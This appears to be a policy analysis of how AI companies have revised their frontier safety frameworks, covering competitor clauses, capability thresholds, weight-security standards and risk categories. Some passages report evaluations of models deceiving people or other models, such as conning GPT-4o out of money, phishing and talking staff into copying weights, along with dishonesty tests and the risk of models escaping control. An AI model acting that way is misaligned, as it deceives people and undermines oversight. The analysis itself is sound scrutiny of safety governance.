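In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

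Anthropic's lead limits how long this promise could delay it. If it were six months ahead and its rivals kept moving, it would have to wait roughly six months at most. But the promise covers the situation in which a delay makes most sense and Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is weakest, because a leader can wait without immediately letting careless rivals set the pace.

The second scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has developed a highly capable model or soon will. If all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must at least match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. In the third scenario, a single competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to match it, but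 does not necessarily have to delay.

Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries the company most. It also does not require a delay if Anthropic cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are, and the company admits that it will often lack this information. Anthropic promises to use its best judgement, but the first two scenarios require clear or strong evidence, so it will usually be free to continue when it is unsure.

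Events in November 2026 nearly tested the first scenario. Anthropic defines a highly capable model by its automated-research threshold, so when it announced that it had reached that threshold, it had probably met one of the two requirements for being in the lead. The other was clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and Anthropic did not cite a lead over its rivals when it explained its training delay later that month.

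Anthropic can still use the marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, but it now makes that argument in a Risk Report. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on this argument, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report. OpenAI's and Google's competitor provisions contain no comparable requirement for approval from outside the executive team.

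| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What may or must change | Remaining limit | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Presumably the board, as for other policy changes | May lower required safeguards | None on how far | Must acknowledge the overall risk from AI |
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival builds a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | May lower safeguards in that category | No meaningful rise in risk; still above the rival | Must announce the change and support its claim |
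| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | A similar public model has weaker protection | A "governance function" | May accept weaker safeguards or security | Risk must stay acceptable | None for using the provision |
| Anthropic, 3.0, in the lead | No competitor is close to a highly capable model | Anthropic | Must delay until it can argue that risk is contained | Ends with the lead | None in Appendix A |
| Anthropic, 3.0, careful rivals | All relevant competitors can make that argument | Anthropic | Must match them, and delay if necessary | Needs strong evidence about all of them | None in Appendix A |
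| Anthropic, 3.0, one better safeguard | A competitor has a better measure at similar cost | Anthropic | Must make a significant effort to match it | No delay required | None in Appendix A |

### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses to lower its safeguards. OpenAI must announce any use of section 4.3, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has not used the clause. It tightened its safeguards in the summer of 2026. Google's silence is very weak evidence, since its staff could factor a rival's weak safeguards into an internal assessment without telling anyone.

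OpenAI would invoke its clause if it announced that it now required less protection in, say, cybersecurity because a rival had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would do the equivalent if it published a Risk Report in which it called the industry's overall risk high and justified continuing partly by pointing to other developers' models. Anthropic could also invoke Appendix A by announcing that it would delay because it was in the lead.

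Rewriting the policy does not count as using a competitor clause, even if the company gives competition as its reason. Anthropic could have used the old footnote only by identifying a rival that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it needed only a forecast about rivals in general to issue version 3.0. The conditions in a competitor clause therefore constrain a company only if changing the whole policy is no easier than meeting them.

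Legal risk may also discourage companies from using their clauses openly. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, guards against it and later weakens those safeguards will struggle to claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the illness. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. An announcement under section 4.3 could give a claimant useful evidence, which makes the quieter route in section 4.2 more attractive to OpenAI.

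### When one company's restraint prevents harm

The best argument for a clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards in response to competitors is that safeguards cost money and drive away customers, and may achieve little if dangerous users can go elsewhere. A company that keeps its safeguards could lose influence over the industry without making anyone safer. How much harm the safeguards would prevent depends on how many dangerous users would switch to a rival's model.

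In a hypothetical example, three developers, A, B and C, have safeguards that stop 99%, 95% and 60% of misuse attempts. A is considering lowering its safeguard to 61%, the lowest whole percentage that is still above C's. A thousand people each try once to misuse A's model, and every success does the same amount of harm.

Suppose first that the three models are equally capable, and that everyone knows which is least protected and can switch to it freely. All thousand people then choose C's model and 400 of them succeed, so A's expensive 99% safeguard prevents no more harm than a 61% safeguard would.

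If A's model is also the most capable and the only one that can do what these people want, nobody switches. Then 10 attempts succeed with the 99% safeguard and 390 with the 61% safeguard, so A prevents 380 successful attempts by keeping the 99% one.

Most real cases would fall between the two. If a share *s* of the thousand can switch to C's model and do the same harm with it, they will do so under either safeguard, and A's decision affects only the rest. Among those who stay, lowering the safeguard from 99% to 61% lets through an extra 38 attempts in every hundred. A therefore prevents 380 × (1 − *s*) successful attempts by keeping the 99% safeguard.

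| Share who would switch to C | Successful attempts A prevents by keeping 99% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 38 |
| 50% | 190 |
| None | 380 |

The zero in the first row assumes that each person tries only one model. If everyone tries all three and the safeguards fail independently, the results change. With A at 99%, a person fails on all three with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 0.56, so roughly 436 people succeed. With A at 61%, that probability falls to about 0.35, and roughly 652 succeed. A's stronger safeguard now prevents more than 200 successes, even though people can switch models freely. Real safeguards probably share some weaknesses, so the true effect would be smaller, but a second poorly protected model still gives an attacker another chance.

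Williams and colleagues doubt that all misusers would switch to a less protected model. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but criminals may not know which model is least protected and may use a famous one instead. They also think an attacker would probably gain something from combining models, because one may be strong where another is weak.

These doubts matter most for the leading companies, which include several that wrote these clauses. The more capable a company's model is than its rivals', the fewer misusers will settle for a rival's model. OpenAI's trigger is too coarse to account for this, because two models can both have High capability in cybersecurity while one is much more useful to an attacker.

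Switching matters much less for other kinds of harm. If a model gives dangerous health advice by accident, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a competitor's bad advice does not replace it. Switching matters even less for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their makers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. OpenAI's section 4.3 nevertheless covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking. Its second condition, read carefully, should rule out most adjustments for self-improvement, because the rival's risk adds to OpenAI's own.

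The example also leaves out what A loses by keeping its safeguard. If its customers move to C, A's influence shrinks and more people use a badly protected model. Williams and colleagues accept that companies may worry about this, but note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future regulation. A downward clause is most defensible when almost everyone who would misuse the model could switch to a competitor's and the safeguard is very costly. A company would need evidence of both before using the clause.

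### How small increases add up

Suppose each of the three developers has its own thousand misusers, who do not switch to another developer's model. At first, 10 attempts succeed against A, 50 against B and 400 against C, or 460 in total. If A and B both weaken their safeguards until they block only 61% of attempts, the total rises to 1,180, though both can still truthfully say that they protect their models better than C does.

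A single jump of that size should fail OpenAI's test of not meaningfully increasing overall risk. But suppose the companies treat any increase below 10% as too small to matter and always measure it from the current total. Ten successive increases of just under 10% would each pass the test but together raise the total harm from 460 to 1,180.

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They distinguish it from a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one company lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind. In both cases, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for everyone, and a new entrant with even weaker safeguards could start another round.

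Mistakes about rivals could make the problem worse. To use such a clause properly, a company must judge how capable another company's model is, how good its safeguards are, and how its own change would affect the total risk. Companies often find it hard to tell how capable even their own models are, and they keep some safeguards secret from one another. Suppose C's safeguards actually stop 90% of attempts, but A sees only enough of them to estimate 60%. A then lowers its own to 61% and becomes the least protected of the three. If B and C have similar clauses, they can now cite A to justify weakening their own safeguards.

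A fixed baseline would limit this drift. If the companies measured every increase from the original 460, they would see that the total had risen by about a third after three steps. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for some purposes. Version 2.2 of its policy compared a model's help with weapons to online resources from 2023, and its current threshold for new kinds of weapons refers to a world with only the best models of that year. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, a Risk Report may compare the company's models with those its rivals have now.

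The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that fixed standards are consistent and clear, but argues that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. This is a reason to allow exceptions, but not to measure each exception from the last one, which hides the cumulative effect.

### Matching down and matching up

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. For example, two developers might score 3 points each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets nothing and the careless one gets 4. Each developer scores more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both were careful.

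A conditional promise can change this result. Suppose both developers publicly promise to be careful only as long as the other is. They now get 3 points each. Neither gains by becoming careless, because the other would do the same and both would fall to 1. A developer that promises to be careful unconditionally can end up with 0. This supports Anthropic's view that promises may need to depend on what competitors do. But a conditional promise works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and respond before the other gains a lasting advantage.

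In this simple game, matching a rival downward and matching it upward are the same rule. They differ when a company cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Under section 4.3, OpenAI may not relax its safeguards until it has rigorously confirmed that a rival's are weaker. Until Anthropic has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, Appendix A does not require it to delay to match them. Companies usually have poor information about their rivals, so OpenAI's permission to relax may constrain it more than Anthropic's promise to improve constrains Anthropic. This holds only if OpenAI does not use section 4.2 to avoid the conditions in section 4.3.

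Both kinds of clause become weaker as the number of competitors grows. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that their models are safe, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors would then apply in only about a third of cases. In the other two thirds, at least one rival would fall short, which might give a company with a downward clause a reason to relax its commitments.

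OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an upward clause applies. If the monitoring OpenAI then made compulsory was a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and no costlier for Anthropic to adopt, Appendix A required Anthropic to make a significant effort to match it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but Anthropic itself judges whether a competitor's safeguard is better than its own.

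Williams and colleagues explain that European transport regulation pushes standards up more strongly, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. For the three invented developers, the reference point would be A's 99%, not C's 60%. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison is imperfect because a transport regulator can ground the worst operator, while an AI company has no such power over its rivals. A legal minimum for all developers would remove some of this difficulty.

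Conditional promises also require better information than companies now have. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes the safety researcher Hobbhahn saying it is "always hard to tell from the outside" whether a company is sincere about pausing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If those tools let companies check one another's safeguards, Anthropic would find it harder to claim that it doesn't know what precautions its rivals take, and OpenAI would have to base any relaxation on evidence that others could examine.

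## Capability thresholds and required safeguards

A company can loosen a safety framework without deleting any of its promises. It can keep the same list of dangerous abilities and the same safeguards but raise the threshold at which the safeguards become compulsory. Or it can keep the threshold and reduce the safeguards required of models that reach it. These edits often change only a few words in a table or footnote, and there is usually a credible technical case for them.

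Zhu coded 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds and found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from them. A company may drop a number because the number measures the wrong thing or because one of its models is about to reach it, and readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in its tests, which meant roughly that a model had to be far enough below a threshold to stay below it after another sixfold scale-up. A year later, Anthropic removed the figure and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of testing models was too immature to support such precise predictions. This explanation is probably right, but Anthropic had also just failed to meet the requirement it removed.

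### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

One of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels concerns models that speed up AI research. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind changed the definition's description of AI progress from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from ...".

The "2x" example gave readers a rough idea of how much acceleration counted as substantial, though it never strictly bound Google to act at a doubling. If AI tools made progress 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, Google would have struggled to deny that this met the old definition, but it could now argue that the acceleration is not substantial.

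The missing dates also matter, because "historical rates" can include recent, faster years. If progress in the comparison period ran at 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, doubling it would mean three times the 2020–2024 rate.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of Google's framework and presented the revision as a refinement of how the company assesses risk. Zhu notes that the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". That description is hard to defend for this threshold. Researchers have no agreed unit for AI progress, and "2x" suggests more precision than anyone can achieve. Google could have cited these problems to justify the change, but they are a reason to define the unit and don't explain why Google removed the dates.

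A public measure is especially useful for this threshold. Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) that it may judge the threshold partly from information about its own progress in accelerating research. Outsiders can test a released model's knowledge of biology, but they can't see how fast research is progressing inside Google's laboratories.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

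A threshold has no effect until someone tests the model, so the rule for when to test matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required comprehensive testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. The policy defined this as either "4x or more in Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

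Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with how efficient the training methods are. A fourfold increase is the improvement Anthropic would get by training the earlier model with four times the computing power. If Anthropic doubled the computing power and made its methods 2.5 times as efficient, the increase would be fivefold and the tests would be due. If the methods were only 1.5 times as efficient, the increase would be threefold, and Anthropic could wait until the six-month limit to run the tests.

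If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow further training before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, but only if the increase was less than fourfold.

Anthropic dropped the trigger in its 2026 rewrite. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it now publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has analysed before. For a model used only internally, the extra analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

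Anthropic's current policy could be stricter or looser than the old one for a model near the old threshold. For a model with a fivefold increase that Anthropic keeps for internal use, the old policy called for comprehensive tests, ideally finished within about a month. The current policy requires an extra analysis only if Anthropic first concludes that the model poses much greater risks. For a released model with only a threefold increase but a striking new skill, the old policy could have allowed months without comprehensive tests, while the current one may require an analysis at once.

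Anthropic had good technical grounds for replacing effective compute as a measure. It had already called the measure an open research question and warned that it might adopt another metric "in a similar spirit". Effective compute also missed improvements made after pretraining, so the policy needed a calendar limit as well. But Anthropic did not adopt another metric. The old trigger applied before anyone had judged how dangerous the new model was. Now Anthropic must make that judgment before the extra analysis is required, even though the analysis is partly meant to establish how dangerous the model is.

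### xAI's honesty score

xAI used to count a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK among its criteria for acceptable risk. In June 2026 it replaced this with a qualitative criterion.

MASK distinguishes lying from honest mistakes. The testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. An answer counts as dishonest if it contradicts the model's belief.

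Under the old criterion, a model with a rate of 49% passed and one with 51% failed, and an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test. A qualitative criterion lets xAI accept or reject either model after weighing the evidence as a whole.

xAI has not explained the change. Zhu found no published account of any of its revisions. There are reasonable objections to the old number: it tolerated a model that lied almost half the time, and lying in a conversation is at best a rough guide to whether a model would sabotage its developer. A company can also train its models to do well on a known test. These are arguments for a lower limit and for more tests, though, and xAI could have kept the score as a minimum alongside a broader judgement. If its next models were scoring close to one half, the old limit was about to bind. If they were scoring far below it, xAI gave up little by removing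 it.

### Anthropic's line for automated research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

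Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a single threshold, which is met if either a model can replace "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times their cost, or automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

A model might be able to do everything a junior researcher does but not plan or run a research programme. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have reached the lower of the two levels for AI research capability. Anthropic would then have needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The same model would not reach the merged threshold by replacing staff. Anthropic merged the levels two weeks after it acknowledged that ruling out the lower one was becoming difficult.

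Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage would probably cover such a model, because it applies to capable AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These criteria fit the danger better than a comparison with a junior employee. But Anthropic has lost the early warning that version 2.2 provided with a checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

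The other changes concern the meaning of "dramatic acceleration". In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others doubling the pace at which models improve. Doubling the pace is harder, because researchers who are twice as productive may still have to wait for computing power.

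Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy settled on the harder test. It also changed the baseline from 2018–2024 to "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic said on its website that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

Version 3.4 added another condition in July 2026. Progress must now be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.

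In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Suppose that ninefold growth was both the 2018–2024 rate and the fastest sustained rate without AI's help, and compare two hypothetical years. In the first, other sources of progress have slowed, so growth would be fourfold without AI's help and is 16-fold with it. In the second, they have sped up, so growth would be 12-fold without AI's help and is 100-fold with it.

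| Version | Growth needed for a doubling | Slow year: 4-fold without AI, 16-fold with it | Fast year: 12-fold without AI, 100-fold with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, read as a doubling of progress | 81-fold | Not met | Met |
| 3.1 | The square of growth without AI | Met (needs 16-fold) | Not met (needs 144-fold) |
| 3.4 | The higher of the two | Not met (needs 81-fold) | Not met (needs 144-fold) |

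Version 3.4 requires both conditions, so its threshold is at least as hard to meet as version 3.1's. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead to even greater acceleration".

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. In the slow year described above, AI is mostly making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic argues that the overall trend might continue rather than accelerate. This reasoning makes sense as a way to forecast runaway progress.

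Comparing Anthropic's overall progress with the past pace makes less sense as a way to decide how well to guard a model. Suppose an AI system doubles the pace of research in a year when Anthropic's other sources of progress are slowing. The slowdown doesn't make the system less valuable to a thief, and a state with plenty of computing power might get the acceleration that Anthropic did not. Since crossing this threshold also calls for ambitious security projects, it would have been safer to let either this comparison or one with the pace of research without the AI system trigger it.

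### New kinds of weapons

In version 3.3 (May 2026), Anthropic made its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. The previous threshold was whether a model could "significantly help threat actors", such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

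Under the new text, which version 3.4 keeps, a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes must be able to use the model to carry out the whole project without recruiting the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, it would otherwise have needed. The weapon now needs only the potential for consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

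If a model greatly speeds up a team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and the team already includes a leading specialist, the model would probably have crossed the old threshold. It may not cross the new one, because it doesn't replace anyone on the team. A model that guides a team without a specialist from design to release of a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19 would have stayed below the old threshold but would cross the new one.

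Anthropic's stated reason was to "better track the threat model of concern". Lowering the required harm is easy to justify, since another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be a catastrophe. Focusing on scarce specialists is also plausible if they are the main obstacle. I am more worried about the requirement that the model support the whole project. A model could handle nine steps out of ten and leave the team needing only a few days of a specialist's time, which is much easier to get than recruiting one. Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes, this would count as a weakening, but whether it makes a dangerous model more likely to fall below the threshold depends on the model.

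### Which attackers the safeguards must stop

In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, reducing what it had to do once a model crossed the capability thresholds but leaving the thresholds themselves unchanged. The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, though a footnote limits which employees the standard covers.

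In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, effective 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. Insiders are sophisticated if they have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered a disgruntled engineer with ordinary skills who could request access to those systems, even if no foreign state was involved. Anthropic did not say how many employees met this definition or exactly which systems it meant.

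Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) confirms the date. Anthropic called the protections a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them. But it could not rule that out, and its policy required the stricter safeguards in such cases. Anthropic therefore first had to meet the narrower standard shortly after it took effect.

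Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the main danger at this level was that many users would get unguarded help with weapons, and a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. Second, few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. Third, at the lower threshold for automated research, the concern was sabotage by AI inside the company, which does not require theft.

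The first argument is a fair comparison, but it understates the harm a theft would do. One thief can publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic can't fix a stolen copy the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that stolen weights would let attackers escape the company's monitoring and safeguards and give them the persistent access that its weapons scenarios depend on. The argument about small numbers has the same weakness, since one successful thief would be enough. The argument about automated research is even weaker, because a model that can do a junior researcher's work would help a careless competitor or a hostile government do research faster.

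Anthropic's security improved even as its standard narrowed. It reported more than 100 new controls. Employees who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. These requirements hinder dishonest employees as well as outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, a threat the standard still covered.

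Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are large, this can give the company time to notice a theft. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than eleven days. The limits in 2025 were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until it was very difficult to steal the weights without being noticed.

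An outsider would need to see the same controls assessed against the version 2.1 footnote, and know how many employees could request access, to tell whether Anthropic would have failed its old standard. Anthropic promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. In its current policy, it recommends that developers who have automated research guard even against malicious employees with the highest levels of access. This fits its argument that insiders matter more as models become more capable, but it is a recommendation to the industry, not a promise.

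xAI has reduced what it must do to test its safeguards. It dropped a commitment to external red-team testing, in which people from outside the company try to defeat a model's protections. Suppose xAI's staff find no way past the protections on a new model, but a newcomer with unfamiliar methods could find one. The old commitment gave xAI a chance to discover this before criminals did. xAI may still hire outside testers, but its framework no longer obliges it to.

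xAI published no argument against outside tests, such as that they are slow, that they spread dangerous information, or that automated attacks now find more weaknesses. Anthropic's experience suggests that outside tests can help. A reward programme for outside testers, along with other attacks on its new protections, revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then found ways to fix. Anthropic has since automated much of this work, but it needed the outsiders' discoveries to show that its automated system was as good.

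### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

In April 2026 Google DeepMind revised its framework, mostly making it stricter. Zhu counted 10 strengthened commitments, 11 new ones, and 6 that Google weakened, removed or relocated.

The biggest addition in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is a set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. They sit below the critical levels for weapons and for research and misalignment, and are meant to capture "significant risks that may manifest at a lower capability threshold". Under version 3.0, Google treated a model below every critical level as posing an acceptable level of severe risk. It could therefore have released a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, but not enough to reach the critical level, without any further step under the framework. Under version 3.1, if such a model reaches the new level, Google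 must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before release.

Google also deleted "for example" from its conditions for accepting the risk of a model that had reached a critical level. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so Google could have accepted a model on other grounds that it never named. Version 3.1 introduces them with "if" alone, so a model has to meet them. This change made the policy stricter, whereas Google removed the "2x" example without putting anything firmer in its place.

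The treatment of misalignment changed most. In 2025 Google DeepMind described its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attached no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 has a tracked level for misalignment, and to accept the risk Google must judge either that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option could let Google accept the risk too easily, because developers still find it hard to establish what a model is inclined to do when it is not being tested.

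Google also raised its security requirements for misuse. A commentary on the revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the new Security Level 2+ builds on the second of RAND's levels and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google added insider threats to its standard about a year after Anthropic excluded many of them from its own. Google kept the provision that lets it accept less than the recommended level.

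Changes that strengthen a safety policy deserve as much suspicion as changes that weaken it, since a company can look stricter by promising what it already does. Part of this revision may do that. For the tracked level on research and misalignment, Google can find its security adequate on the basis of "mitigations already in place", so a model could reach the new level without Google having to add any security measures. The duty to assess the remaining risk is more demanding, because it applies to models that previously required no such assessment.

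Some of Google's changes weaken the rules for when it must reassess a model. In version 3.0, Google promised a further risk assessment if an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1 keeps that condition but requires the assessment only if Google also believes that the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. For example, an update that made a model much better at programming would have triggered a new assessment under version 3.0. Now Google can first run a shorter set of tests and skip the full assessment if they suggest that the model is still well below the thresholds.

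This is a sensible way to save effort when a company updates its models often, and the shorter tests provide some protection. But Google's stated reason for the old rule was that a material change in a model's capabilities may have changed its risks or undermined the earlier justification. Google now does the full assessment only if someone there believes that one of these things may have happened.

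Google also gave itself more freedom with its alert thresholds, which it sets below the critical levels to give early warning. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". Google may well have set some thresholds too low, and those should be raised. But without knowing the old and new thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting a mistake or repeatedly raising a threshold to keep its models below it.

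## Risk categories dropped, added or moved

A capability threshold can delay a model's release only if the company tests for that capability. Before release, OpenAI must test for a list of risks it calls Tracked Categories, and it can't release a model that crosses a threshold in one of them until safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI removes a risk from the list, it can still study the risk and forbid harmful uses, but the framework no longer requires it to delay a model over a worrying test result.

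OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to test for these before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. It called the list a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list and loosened its commitments on autonomy and nuclear weapons.

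### Persuasion as a tracked category

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model's persuasion risk by the kind of human persuasion it could reproduce at almost no cost. A low-risk model was about as convincing as a low-quality article. A medium-risk model matched ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high-risk model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

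OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In the framework's example, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI delays deployment until safeguards lower the score to medium, and protects the weights from thieves such as foreign disinformation groups. The company's leadership approves the plan, the board can overrule that decision, and outside auditors check the new score if OpenAI can find qualified ones.

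Besides politics, the category covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. In OpenAI's sample tests, a model might try to write a phishing email that got employees to enter their passwords, slip a hidden weakness into code that staff would run, or talk an employee into copying the weights of the company's own models.

### What the tests found

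In 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category. In February 2025, OpenAI gave medium persuasion ratings to GPT-4.5 and to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. None of these ratings would have prevented a model's release.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* describes a test based on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In 3,000 evaluations, human judges rated the persuasiveness of replies written by people and by AI models. A randomly chosen reply from deep research, or any other model tested, had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI said it had not seen models perform far better than humans, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

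Two other tests used GPT-4o as the target. In one, a model playing a con artist tried to get GPT-4o to hand over some of an imaginary $100. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, often by asking for just $2 or $3. Deep research succeeded in 36% but took more money overall. In the other test, a model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%.

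These tests measured something very different from the levels in the framework. A judge's rating of one reply doesn't show how many voters would change their minds after months of conversation, and GPT-4o may be easier or harder to fool than a person. OpenAI acknowledged in both system cards that real-world risk also depends on how people personalise content, spread it and repeat it over time, and said it was reconsidering its approach.

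The deep research system card at first seemed to link OpenAI's rethink of persuasion risk to its decision to keep deep research out of its API, which other companies use to build on its models. According to a correction to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI later said that the wording was a mistake and the two were separate. The episode is therefore not an example of persuasion risk delaying a release.

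### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Seven weeks after publishing the deep research system card, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework. It would rely on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In the framework, OpenAI also cited its research on emotional well-being, its work with C2PA, a group that develops ways to record the origin of digital content, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

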